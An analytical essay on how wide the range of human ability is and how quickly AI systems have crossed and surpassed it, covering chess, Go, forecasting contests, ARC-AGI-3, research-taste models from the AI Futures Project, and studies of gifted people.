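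Some of these figures depend heavily on the yardstick. An easier Putnam paper, for example, would have put the same students closer together.

The psychologist David Wechsler, who later devised the Wechsler scale, looked in 1935 at measures with a true zero, such as running speed. He compared the best and worst person in a thousand and found that the best was often only two or three times as good. If such a measure follows a normal curve with mean m and standard deviation s, and these two people are three SDs above and below the mean, their ratio is

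r = (m + 3s) / (m − 3s)

A ratio of 2 makes the standard deviation about 11 percent of the mean, and a ratio of 3 makes it about 17 percent. The top person among 8.2 billion, 6.3 standard deviations above the mean, would then be only about 1.7 to 2 times as good as the average person. The number of digits that adults can repeat, usually five to nine, fits this pattern. IQ has no true zero, so we can't use it to tell whether intelligence fits too.

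Wechsler's narrow ratios for single abilities and Shockley's wide ones for research output can both be right if, as Shockley suggested, research depends on several abilities whose effects multiply. If publishing a paper takes eight separate abilities, such as choosing a good problem and knowing when to stop, a researcher who is 50 percent better at each will publish about 26 times as much, because 1.5⁸ is about 26. By the same arithmetic, a machine twice as good as the best scientist at each ability would publish 256 times as much.

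The two approaches also include different people. AI Impacts counts people in a coma, which stretches the range down to zero on any task. Comparing the best and worst in a thousand leaves out nearly everyone with a severe brain injury.

The choice of task matters just as much. In an online debate about the breadth of human ability, one participant argued that the average person is closer to an ant than to the best humans at tasks like discovering general relativity, because neither the ant nor the average person can do them at all. A critic replied that this argument is circular, because those tasks were chosen on the grounds that only the most able people can do them. The critic argued that such tasks would separate the most able people from everyone else however narrow the human range was.

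Another participant proposed that every mental task requires a minimum level of ability. People find a task interesting when that minimum falls between the abilities of the least and most able humans. On such a task, mice, chimpanzees and many people will score near zero, while Einstein will score far higher. On a task that animals can also do, such as finding a way through a maze, people are likely to look much more alike.

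In an experiment from the 1960s, monkeys needed 1,470 trials to learn to pick the odd one out of a group of objects, chimpanzees needed 1,310, children aged four to six needed 760 and the best humans needed 138. The children needed 710 fewer trials than the monkeys, and the best humans needed 622 fewer than the children, so the two gaps are similar in absolute terms. The gap between the children and the best humans is much larger in relative terms, because the children learned about twice as fast as the monkeys and the best humans learned 5.5 times as fast as the children. The gap among humans isn't trivial by either measure, although it partly reflects the children's age.

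### Alexander's attempt to reconcile the two views

Grace's data on chess and other games show that programs took decades to progress from mediocre to excellent human play. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, tries to explain this in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017). He had once found Yudkowsky's diagram convincing, and thought that if AI reached mouse level in 2020 and chimpanzee level in 2030, it might reach the level of an average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein's level the next day.

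One possible explanation for the wide human range, from Grace, is that harmful mutations spread people out below the best version of a shared design. Alexander worries that this doesn't solve the main puzzle, because the gap between a mouse and an average person still seems immeasurably larger than the gap between an average person and Einstein.

A second possibility is that people do chess and mental arithmetic with brain circuits that evolved for something else. Alexander compares this to a girl who has a powerful gaming computer but whose parents have blocked everything on it except Minecraft, a building game. She can build a calculator out of Minecraft blocks, but it will be absurdly slow. Perhaps great chess players have found a less roundabout way to use their brains than bad ones have. But driving relies on recognising objects and moving among them, which brains evolved to do, and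 in 2017 self-driving cars also seemed stuck between the worst and the best human drivers.

It could also be that machines are far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others, so that their overall performance falls within the human range. Alexander thinks this is true but is surprised that the average falls there so often.

He thinks the most complete explanation is that the everyday diagram is right. He imagines a "zoological IQ" on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. A program that started at zero and gained four points a year would match a chimpanzee after five years and Einstein after another 45. It would spend more than 37 of those 45 years within the human range.

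He made the numbers up, and the biological data he offers are ambiguous. The encephalization quotient, which compares an animal's brain size with the size expected for its body, is about 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for humans. The step from chimpanzee to human is larger than the step from mouse to chimpanzee if measured as a difference (5 versus 2), but smaller if measured as a ratio (3 versus 5). In a sample of 46 men, brain volume ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres. That range of 450 cubic centimetres is not much smaller than the 550 between the smallest of those brains and a large chimpanzee brain of 500. But brain volume is only a rough guide to intelligence.

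A human range as wide as Alexander describes would give people more warning of superintelligence if progress were steady. But it would also mean that evolution increased intelligence enormously in a short time, which suggests that a working design is easy to scale up. Alexander compares this to the hydrogen bomb, which was hard to invent but easy to make bigger.

### How long machines took to cross the range

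AI Impacts recorded when machines reached the bottom and the top of the human range on several tasks. If the range is as narrow as Yudkowsky depicts it, machines should take much longer to reach it than to cross it.

| Task | First attempt to human beginner | Human beginner to top level | Standard for the top level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | About 0 years | 1957–2006, about 49 years | A rating above the best human's |
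| Go | Under 19 years | Before 1987–2017, over 30 years | Beating the top-ranked player |
| Draughts | Under 10 years | About 1956–1994, over 33 years | Drawing with the champion |
| StarCraft | About 0 years | 1998–2018, about 20 years | Beating a strong professional |
| ImageNet (naming what is in a photo) | Over 14 years | 2012–2015, 3 years | Beating one trained person |

The chess dates come from AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). A program from 1957, apparently the first that could play a complete game, had a rating of around 800, typical of a human beginner. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but winning one match doesn't prove that a player is stronger overall. AI Impacts therefore ends the crossing in 2006, when the program Rybka reached a rating of 2902, against 2851 for Kasparov. Between 1957 and 2006,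 the top program's rating rose by an average of about 43 points a year.

Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, could not date precisely when programs entered the human range, because early programs seldom played in tournaments. Programs crossed the last part of that range suddenly. Alexander notes that no program had beaten a professional in an even game as late as September 2015, and that AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one the following March.

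In draughts, the top of the human range is a judgment call. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) uses the 1994 match in which the program Chinook drew six games with Marion Tinsley before Tinsley withdrew because of cancer, though Chinook never beat him. The StarCraft estimate also isn't based on a win over the best player. Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, uses AlphaStar's win over a professional who had finished about 13th in that year's championship circuit, and warns that the comparison depends on how fast the program is allowed to issue commands.

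AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) uses makeshift estimates for both ends of the human range. The low end is the median error rate of 19 percent among five people who tried the task, some of them friends of the researchers. The high end is the 5.1 percent error rate of the better of two people who had practised for an earlier study. Software's error rate fell from 15.3 percent in 2012 to 4.5 percent in 2015. Nobody competes seriously at naming photographs, so a talented specialist might have done much better, and software would then have taken longer to cross the range.

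The results for games are the opposite of what Yudkowsky's diagram predicts, but board games hardly have a range below the human beginner. A program that makes legal moves and looks a move or two ahead already plays about as well as someone who has just learned the rules. Animals don't play chess, but they do recognise objects, so vision is a fairer test of the diagram. In vision, machines took over 14 years to match untrained people and only three more to surpass a trained person.

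The list of tasks is also biased towards slow crossings. A commenter on Alexander's essay observed that people hold contests against machines only when both sides have a chance. Nobody holds a contest in adding long columns of figures, because machines passed people at it almost immediately. Suppose machines start on new tasks at a steady rate, and take 40 years to cross the human range on half of them and one year on the other half. At any moment, 40 of every 41 tasks on which machines are within the human range will be slow ones. This bias may also explain why machines' mixture of strengths and weaknesses seemed to Alexander to average out at human level so often.

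### Faster crossings in 2026

Forecasting gives a recent series of measurements. The website Metaculus asks people and AI systems for probabilities of future events, such as whether a company will file to go public by a certain date. It compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports these scores, in which a negative number means that the professionals did better:

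| Season | Bot team's score per question |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The scores are logarithmic, so on a yes-or-no question, a lead of 20 points means giving the actual outcome a probability about 22 percent higher, such as 61 percent instead of 50. The human lead in summer 2026 was so small that chance could easily explain it.

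The low point of −20.03 may exaggerate the improvement. Metaculus gives it a 95 percent confidence interval of about −29 to −11 and notes that the bots' true level could have been −15 in all four earlier seasons. Even so, the gap closed within about a year. In summer 2026, four of the ten individual professionals still beat every bot.

The bots had passed ordinary people not long before. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, the median member of the public ranked only 22nd by October 2025 on ForecastBench, a separate test run by the Forecasting Research Institute. In July 2026 the institute announced that *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. AI therefore took at least nine months to go from the level of the average person to that of a superforecaster, but far less than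 the decades it took in chess.

Scores have risen even faster on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which players must work out how unfamiliar, game-like environments operate. When the test came out in March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* that people could solve every environment and that leading AI models scored under 1 percent. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent, according to ARC Prize results that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. That run used a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, and the model scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup. Because people could already solve every environment, a perfect score can't show how far a model surpasses them.

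### What a crossing time measures

How long machines take to cross the human range depends on its width and on how fast they improve. Even if the range in forecasting is as wide as the one in chess, machines could cross it sooner because progress is now faster. From the 1960s on, computer hardware became roughly 100 to 1,000 times more powerful each decade, while the best chess programs gained about 400 rating points per decade. Computing power therefore grew by about 10 to 15 orders of magnitude during the 49-year crossing in chess. If effective compute now grows tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, a crossing that needed the same increase would take 10 to 15 years.

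This calculation is rough, because effective compute includes better algorithms and the hardware figure doesn't. But it suggests that faster growth in computing alone doesn't explain why some recent crossings have taken only about a year. Investment has also risen, and METR's time horizons now double about twice as fast as in its original study.

The chess programs of 1957 worked from the rules and their programmers' ideas, while a language model learns from a vast amount of human writing, much of it by experts. It can go from average to expert partly by imitation, without anyone discovering how to design a better mind. Fast progress through the human range may therefore mean that people have described the range thoroughly in writing, rather than that it is narrow. Imitation will help less above the best humans, where there is no expert text to learn from, so progress within the range is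 an unreliable guide to how fast systems will improve beyond it.

Forecasting contests can let machines copy human answers, so Metaculus hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots. On ForecastBench, forecasters can see the current price in a prediction market, where people bet on the outcome. *The copier line* calculates that 442 of 527 forecasters there did worse than the price they saw, and that none demonstrably beat it.

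The dates also depend on whether one measures the progress of a whole field or of a single system. Researchers needed decades to produce a program that could beat the best Go players, but later programs learned the game from scratch within days. The human range might be far narrower than the table shows if everyone trained for years, because much of the gap between a beginner and a master comes from practice.

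### The room above the best humans

A wide human range does not imply that there is little room above it, and a narrow one does not imply that there is a lot. Chess offers numbers for both. Rough ratings would be 0 for the weakest human players, 1,000 for a typical player, 2,850 for Magnus Carlsen and 3,620 for the 2022 program Stockfish 15. The last figure is approximate because it comes from games between programs. A player who is d points behind has an expected score of

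E = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. With d = 770, E is about 0.012. Carlsen could expect a little more than one point from 100 games, or about two draws and 98 losses.

The gaps between these four players are 1,000, 1,850 and 770 points. Carlsen is far to the right of the typical player, as Hofstadter would have drawn it, and the machine is further right. Someone in the debate about human ability argued that the gap between Carlsen and a typical player is more than 100 times the gap between a typical player and a very weak one. That calculation converts rating leads of 1,000 and 1,850 points into odds of about 316 to 1 and 42,000 to 1, which differ by a factor of 133. But odds can't be used as distances on a line, because they multiply from one gap to the next instead of adding up. On the rating scale, where gaps do add up, the gap between Carlsen and the typical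 player is less than twice the gap between the typical player and the very weak one.

Nobody knows how much better chess programs can get. AI Impacts found no upper limit, and programs were still improving in 2020, 14 years after passing the best human. Ratings could stop rising while programs are still improving, because perfect play may lead to a draw. Researchers showed in 2007 that perfect play in draughts ends in a draw, as it does in tic-tac-toe, so in those games a superintelligence could only get better at exploiting its opponents' mistakes.

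*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) is one of the few direct measurements for scientific work. It gave eight open-ended AI research tasks to Claude Opus 5.5 and 24 human experts. The same coding agent ran all the experiments, so the test measured how well each participant chose them and drew conclusions. Claude used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each task. The models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, which implies that they passed the best human attempts only about three and a half months before reaching this level. The best of the 24 experts may be well below the best researcher alive, but the result shows that performance clearly better than that of some very capable people is possible.

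The machine learning researcher Yoshua Bengio suggested that there might not be much room above human intelligence. In a 2015 comment that Brundage quotes, he speculated that AI might run into a "wall" because problems become exponentially more complex, and that human intelligence might face the same wall. This could explain why whales and elephants, which have bigger brains than ours, aren't superintelligent. Chess fits part of his idea, since each additional 400 rating points coincided with a hundredfold or greater increase in computing power. But chess programs surpassed the best humans without hitting a wall, so even if the computing power required rises exponentially, it needn't become prohibitive just above the human level.

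### Tasks that may leave little room

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the species diagram altogether. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argue that what matters is power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings, and that people get theirs from technology. Modern humans have nearly the same biology as their distant ancestors but can alter the planet's climate, so in that sense they are already superintelligent compared with those ancestors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep absorbing new AI tools as they have absorbed earlier technology.

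In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that games give misleading intuitions about superintelligence. They think machines beat people at chess mainly because people calculate slowly, and that few real tasks depend so much on speed. Many other tasks, they argue, have a high "irreducible error" because the outcome is partly random, and trained people are already close to that limit. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

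*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, describes their predictions about forecasting and persuasion as already false or soon to be, and offers the history of chess as a parallel. For some years after Deep Blue's victory, a person working with a program could beat either a person or a program alone. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the human partner can now do little better than defer to the machine. Whether people with AI tools will keep up with AI alone therefore depends on how much the people still contribute.

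Persuasion is hard to test. Narayanan and Kapoor object that some experiments measure only whether a conversation changed someone's belief, when the person risks nothing by changing it, and that others have small stakes, such as giving a £20 bonus to charity. Neither kind of experiment shows that a machine could talk someone into a seriously harmful act. But researchers can't ethically run an experiment that would settle this, so the lack of experimental evidence is a poor reason to believe that people are near the limit of persuasive ability.

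Forecasting has changed considerably since the prediction made in April 2025, when the professionals' lead on Metaculus was about 20 points. Robert de Neufville, who had written that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, changed his mind in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). A bot was then leading the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines, and AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) that AI systems went on to take the top two places.

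The prediction has survived so far, because the bots have matched a team of professionals but not outperformed it. We would expect parity if both sides had reached the limit, but also if the machines were on their way to overtaking the professionals. Several more seasons with a gap near zero would favour Narayanan and Kapoor, particularly if the same models kept improving at other tasks, while a steady lead for the bots would refute their prediction.

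Forecasting scores alone can't show how close anyone is to the limit. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, points out that forecasters can only be compared with one another, because a high success rate means little if the questions are easy. A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If an event has a 70 percent chance given everything one could know, even a perfect forecaster has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and someone who says 60 percent does only slightly worse, at 0.22. In October 2025, superforecasters scored 0.081 on ForecastBench and the best language model scored 0.101. Nobody can tell how much of the superforecasters' 0.081 was avoidable without knowing what a perfect forecaster would be expected to score on those questions.

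That lowest score also depends on what a forecaster can find out and work out. Eclipses seemed unpredictable until astronomers learned to calculate them, though the sky had not become any less random. An election may depend on information that no human team has time to gather, such as thousands of local news reports, and a machine that could read and weigh them all would face a smaller irreducible error than people do. But if the result depends on a storm that nobody can foresee when forecasts are due, the machine will do no better than people.

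## Forecasts that count in gaps between people

Forecasters who expect machines to far surpass the best humans need some way to state the distance. Many take the gap between two kinds of mind we know and use it to describe how far machines will be above the best person.

### From mice to percentiles

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) uses the largest unit of this sort, the gap between a mouse and the most intelligent human. He calls a machine more intelligent than the most intelligent human "AI+", and one that exceeds that human by at least this gap "AI++". His argument for expecting AI++ is that a more intelligent machine should be proportionately better at designing machines. If each generation improves on the last by at least the same proportion as the one before, enough generations will cover any distance.

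The comparison with a mouse doesn't settle where AI++ begins, because the gap can be measured as a difference or as a ratio. On the "zoological IQ" that Alexander made up, a mouse scores 10 and Einstein 200. AI++ starts at 390 if we repeat the difference between them and at 4,000 if we repeat the ratio. If each generation improves by 10 percent, getting from Einstein's level to 390 takes about 7 generations, and getting to 4,000 takes about 31. Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022) attacks a claim about machines "orders of magnitude" more intelligent than the average human, which also presupposes ratios. Thorstad's main objection is that the growth assumptions are implausible. For instance, good ideas become harder to find, so each generation may have to work much harder than the last for the same proportional gain.

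In 2024, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed "Levels of AGI", which rate AI systems against percentiles of skilled adults. A competent system (Level 2) reaches at least the 50th percentile, an expert one (Level 3) the 90th and a virtuoso (Level 4) the 99th. A superhuman system (Level 5) outperforms everyone, and one that does so across the board counts as superintelligent. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces the scheme.

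On a bell curve, the thresholds for Levels 2, 3 and 4 are 0, 1.3 and 2.3 SDs above the average skilled adult. If ten million adults have the skill, the best of them is about 5.2 SDs above average, so Level 4 is wider than Levels 2 and 3 combined. Level 5 has no upper limit. It includes both the chess program Rybka as of 2006, when its rating was 51 points above Kasparov's, and Stockfish 15, which would score roughly 98 points in 100 games against Rybka. Percentiles can't show the gap between the two programs because both outperform every human player.

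*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) defines the margin for each family of tasks as the system's average lead over a team of human experts, divided by the standard error of that lead. It requires a margin of, say, 2 or more. But the standard error shrinks as the number of tasks grows. If an AI leads by one point on average, and the lead varies from task to task with an SD of 10, the margin is 1 with 100 tasks, 2 with 400 and 10 with 10,000, although the AI is equally good in all three cases. The formula measures how sure we can be that the AI is ahead, but is a poor guide to how far ahead it is. The scale also requires evidence of self-improvement, so a tiny lead wouldn't be enough by itself.

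Goldfeder and colleagues propose measuring how quickly and efficiently a system acquires new skills with limited resources, instead of using human performance as the reference point. The unit, such as the number of examples a system needs, would not be capped at human level, though someone would still have to choose which skills to test.

### Twice the gap between ordinary and best

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses the gap between an ordinary professional and the best one as a unit of ability. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives at the end of 2027. The accompanying *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) begins with a "superhuman AI researcher", which is as skilled as the best human researcher at a leading AI company but 30 times faster and available in 30 times as many copies. A "superintelligent AI researcher" is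 better than that by twice the gap between the company's median researcher and its best. Artificial superintelligence has to meet a similar standard at every cognitive task, measured against everyone in each profession.

The gap is "twice" as large "in log space", which means multiplying by the same factor twice. The definition also includes the phrase "2 doublings", which could mean a factor of four however large the original gap was, but the calculation uses the first meaning. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight friends with experience at OpenAI or Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if all their colleagues were as good as the best one instead of the median one. The median answer was 6.25 times, of which a factor of 3.25 was due to "research taste", or skill in choosing experiments and learning from them. Two more gaps therefore multiply the pace of research by 3.25², or about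 10, and the AI's overall speed-up rises from 25-fold to 250-fold.

The group replaced this forecast in December with the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which defines the gap in standard deviations. It imagines drawing researchers without end from whatever process produced the company's staff, for example by visiting parallel Earths. An AI has some percentile p in this endless population, and its position is s = Φ⁻¹(p), the conversion that test makers use for IQ. The AI counts as a superintelligent researcher when

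s(AI) − s(top human) = 2 × (s(top human) − s(median human))

Comparing an AI with an imagined, endless population of researchers gives it a finite score even if it beats every real person. If the top researcher is one in a thousand, or 3.1 SDs above the median, the AI has to reach 9.3 SDs. Only about one researcher in 10²⁰ would be that good, so at a thousand researchers per Earth, finding one would take about 10¹⁷ Earths.

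There is no data on how productive a researcher 9.3 SDs above the median would be. The model assumes that research taste grows by a constant factor with each SD, and it originally put the top researcher at 3.7 times the median. At 9.3 SDs, taste is then 3.7³, or about 51, times the median and about 14 times the top researcher's. The estimate therefore still depends on the constant factor assumed at the start, even though the level is described with percentiles and parallel Earths. The model also includes an upper limit on taste, which slows the growth at extreme levels.

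A definition like this depends on how many people are in the comparison. The best of a thousand is about 3.1 SDs above the median and the best of a million about 4.8, which raises the AI's threshold from 9.3 SDs to more than 14. To address this, the AI Futures Project used a standard population in its definition of general superintelligence. Its "median professional" is the median of everyone who took the SAT, the American university admissions test, assuming they had all trained for the job.

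The 2026 updates changed the forecast dates far more than the unit, which is the gap between the top and median researcher. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) brought forward the date by which a company would rather lay off its human programmers than give up AI for coding. Kokotajlo's median forecast moved from late 2029 to mid 2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Lifland had raised the estimate of the top researcher's advantage over the median from 3.7 to 4 times. Two gaps above the top researcher therefore meant 16 times that researcher's level instead of 14. Lifland also raised the estimated rate at which research taste improves with effective compute by about a tenth. The group's forecasts assume progress as fast as the technology allows, with no deliberate slowdown.

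The large change came in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect the superhuman AI researcher in 2027. In the runs of their model that match METR's estimate, AI typically has the research taste of a median researcher in September 2026, and the median date for the superhuman researcher is February 2027. That leaves about five months for AI to cross the whole gap between a median researcher and the best. A forecaster who also expects two more gaps of the same kind has good reason to ask what those gaps consist of.

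### Adding or multiplying

Suppose the top researcher is 10 times as productive as the median one. We can lay off two further gaps in two ways:

| | Productivity if gaps add | Productivity if gaps multiply |
|---|---|---|
| Median researcher | 1 | 1 |
| Top researcher | 10 | 10 |
| One gap above the top | 19 | 100 |
| Two gaps above the top | 28 | 1,000 |

The machine in the last row is 2.8 times as productive as the best human if gaps add and 100 times as productive if they multiply. More generally, suppose the top researcher is R times as productive as the median. A machine two gaps above the top researcher is then 3 − 2/R times as productive as that researcher if gaps add, which is always less than 3, and R² times as productive if they multiply.

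Whether gaps multiply or add also affects how long it takes to build an AI two gaps beyond the best researcher. In one of Kokotajlo and Lifland's calculations, it takes 10 years' worth of human research to build an AI as good as the median researcher and 5 more to match the best, so one gap increases the total work by 50 percent. If gaps multiply and the same pattern continues, two more gaps raise the total from 15 years to 15 × 1.5², or about 34, which is 19 additional years without help from AI. If gaps add, and the top researcher is again assumed to be 10 times as good as the median, the AI has to improve only 2.8-fold, which takes 3 years on the same curve. AI assistance would shorten both times. Kokotajlo and Lifland are very unsure of their estimate, with an 80 percent interval from 2.3 to 380 years.

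Comparing people at different levels of ability is one way to test whether each gap adds to output or multiplies it. If gaps multiply output, each SD should raise it by the same factor near the top as lower down. The forecasters surveyed 12 people and compared the logarithmic growth in output per SD from the 90th percentile to the top with that from the median to the top. The ratio would be 1 if gaps multiplied output, and about 0.7 if they added to it and the top researcher were 3.7 times as good as the median. The survey answers gave a ratio of 1.01 assuming 1,000 researchers and 0.95 assuming 100. These answers favour multiplication within the human range, but they are 12 people's impressions of their colleagues.

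A hundredfold difference in pay between researchers is compatible with a twofold difference in ability. According to Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026), the best-paid researchers at leading laboratories earn over ten times as much as most of their colleagues, and perhaps over a hundred times as much as an average postdoc. But the economist Sherwin Rosen showed that a slightly better worker can earn far more than others when one person's work reaches a huge market and extra workers can't make up for lower quality. Usain Bolt won the 100 metres at the 2012 Olympics by 0.12 seconds, a margin of about 1 percent, and took nearly all the fame. A researcher whose idea improves a product with a billion users is in the same position.

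Epoch AI's own illustration suggests that some kinds of output can't keep multiplying. In it, a laboratory can run ten large experiments at once, and a very good researcher learns something from two of them while a superstar does so from three. The best possible researcher would learn something from all ten, which is only 3.3 times as many as the superstar. To be 100 times as productive, a machine would have to think of experiments with far more valuable results, or do without most of the experiments. Whether such experiments exist depends on the subject being researched, and we can't find out by surveying researchers.

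Direct tests above the human range would be the best evidence. In Jaffe and Sherburn's test, models' efficiency was still doubling regularly when it passed the best human attempts. If effective compute grew by a steady factor over the same period, each equal proportional increase in compute multiplied efficiency by the same factor, at least until models were 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert. To connect this with gaps between people, researchers would need to give the same tasks to many humans of known rank and place the models on the resulting curve. If each gap adds a fixed amount of efficiency, two gaps could still account for a factor of 2.3, but not for a model 10 times as efficient as the best human.

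Kokotajlo and Lifland have a further argument for ample room above the best humans. Research taste seems to have a long upper tail with no sign of levelling off, and it would be a coincidence if the limit lay exactly at today's best researcher. They speculate that with a thousand or a million Earths, somebody would have about 10 times that researcher's taste. Their own assumptions give a smaller figure. If taste multiplies by a constant factor with each SD, and the top researcher is one in a thousand with 3.25 times the median taste, a million Earths would produce somebody with about 3 times the taste of today's best. Reaching 10 times would take a heavier tail than the bell curve has. The argument from coincidence still holds, because it claims only that there is some room above today's best researcher.

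### Whether more ability keeps yielding more

All these forecasts assume that more ability leads to more achievement. If the benefits stopped at some level within the human range, further gaps above that level might add very little to achievement.

The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth is the best-known test. The psychologist Julian Stanley started it at Johns Hopkins University in 1971, and it has followed several thousand gifted Americans since. Ordinary school tests can't distinguish among such children, who get nearly everything right, so the study gave them the SAT, which is meant for 17-year-olds, when they were about 12 or 13. IQs in the top 1 percent run from about 137 to above 200, which is about a third of the whole range, so there is plenty of variation within that group to study.

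In 2005, Jonathan Wai, David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow reported on a 20-year follow-up of 1,975 participants from the top 1 percent. Those with higher scores at 13 were more likely to have a doctorate, a patent, a high income or tenure at one of the top 50 American universities. Higher scorers might have stayed in education longer, so in 2008 Gregory Park, Lubinski and Benbow compared people with the same highest degree, following 1,586 participants for more than 25 years. At each level, bachelor's, master's and doctorate, the share with a patent or a scientific publication rose with the early SAT score. A separate group of 320 had scored at a level that about one child in 10,000 reaches. By age 38, 44 percent had doctorates, compared with 1 or 2 percent of the population.

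These differences don't prove that ability caused the achievements. A child who does well on the SAT at 12 may also have ambitious parents and a strong interest in mathematics, and a high score can itself bring opportunities. But the results are strong evidence against a threshold above which ability stops mattering. A 2021 study by Matt Brown, Wai and Christopher Chabris also found no such threshold for education, work or health, using four representative samples with 48,558 people in the United States and Britain.

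A 2023 Swedish study seems to point the other way. Marc Keuschnigg, Arnout van de Rijt and Thijs Bol matched the wages of 59,000 men with their scores on compulsory military tests. Average ability rose strongly with pay up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at about one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1 percent of earners scored slightly lower than the earners just below them.

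The American studies measure what people of a given ability achieved, while the Swedish one measures the ability of people at a given wage. Wages could keep rising with ability at every level and the Swedish study would still show this plateau, if the very highest wages depended mostly on family, luck or choice of industry. Able men would then be more likely to become rich, but extremely rich men would be, on average, little more able than well-off ones. The study is good evidence that a society doesn't reserve its best-paid jobs for its most able people. A machine that depended on being hired and promoted would face similar obstacles.

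### Chollet's argument from very high IQs

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC-AGI tests, went further in his 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He concluded that circumstances limit what a brain can achieve, and that a machine more intelligent than its designers would not set off an explosion of ever more intelligent machines. He reasoned that if intelligence alone gave people great power to solve problems, those with extremely high IQs should be transforming the world. He estimated that about 50,000 living people have an IQ of 170 or more, and asked how many of them will solve a problem even a tenth as important as the structure of DNA. James Watson, who helped discover that structure, reportedly had an IQ of 124, and the physicist Richard Feynman one of 126, scores that many mediocre scientists share.

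The figure of 50,000 people with IQs above 170 is a prediction from a bell curve with an SD of 16, not a count. With the usual SD of 15, the curve predicts about 12,000 people above 170 and more than 180 million above 130, or about 15,000 times as many. Even if a person above 170 were 100 times as likely to make a great discovery as a typical person above 130, the larger group would make about 150 such discoveries for every one made by the smaller group. We should therefore expect most famous scientists to have IQs below 170, whether or not extra intelligence is extremely useful.

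Comparing scientists with one another also hides the effect of ability, because universities have already selected them for it. Statisticians call this range restriction. Suppose ability and achievement have a correlation of r in the whole population, and the spread of ability among scientists is only a fraction u of the general spread. The correlation among scientists is then

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

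Suppose the correlation between ability and achievement is 0.5 among people in general (r = 0.5), and the standard deviation of ability among scientists is 0.4 times that of the general population (u = 0.4). The correlation among scientists is then about 0.22. Ability explains 25 percent of the variance in achievement among people in general but only 5 percent among scientists, even though the calculation assumes that ability affects a person's achievement equally in both groups.

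Like everyone else, people with very high IQs need sleep, work on one thing at a time and can't copy themselves. Their careers show what an unusually good human brain can do within those limits, but not what would happen if those limits changed.

Chollet's point about circumstances is harder to answer. Much of what we call human intelligence is in libraries, instruments, institutions and other people, and the most gifted child born 20,000 years ago could not have discovered the structure of DNA. When Lubinski, Benbow and Harrison Kell traced 1,650 participants in the precocious youth study after four decades, only 4.1 percent had tenure at a major research university. A superintelligent machine would need data, equipment and cooperation too. But companies are spending enormous sums to give AI systems good circumstances, and nobody does that for a randomly chosen person with an IQ of 170.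 In Jaffe and Sherburn's test, where circumstances were equal, the machine still outperformed the human experts.

METR's estimate is more relevant to an intelligence explosion than the biographies of gifted people, since it concerns AI that already speeds up AI research. But it doesn't refute Chollet's other argument in the essay, that science progresses at a roughly steady pace despite exponentially growing effort because each advance makes the next one harder. An early acceleration could fade for that reason, and evidence about human ability has no bearing on whether it will.

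### Organisations instead of individuals

If so much human intelligence resides in groups, perhaps a superintelligence should have to beat a group. Genewein and colleagues require an artificial superintelligence to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years. It must do so in a tenth of the time or less, and in virtually all areas of human activity. The experts have only the technology of 2010, because otherwise they could build a superintelligence themselves and let it do the work, and no machine could ever pass the test.

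The bar set by a group that can recruit anyone is at least as high as the bar set by the best individual, because the group can leave the problem to its best member. How much higher depends on the task. In 1999, more than 50,000 people voted on moves in an internet chess game against Kasparov, and they lost. Adding ten thousand more people helps little with this kind of work. But a single genius could not have landed astronauts on the Moon, and the Apollo programme employed about 400,000 people at its peak.

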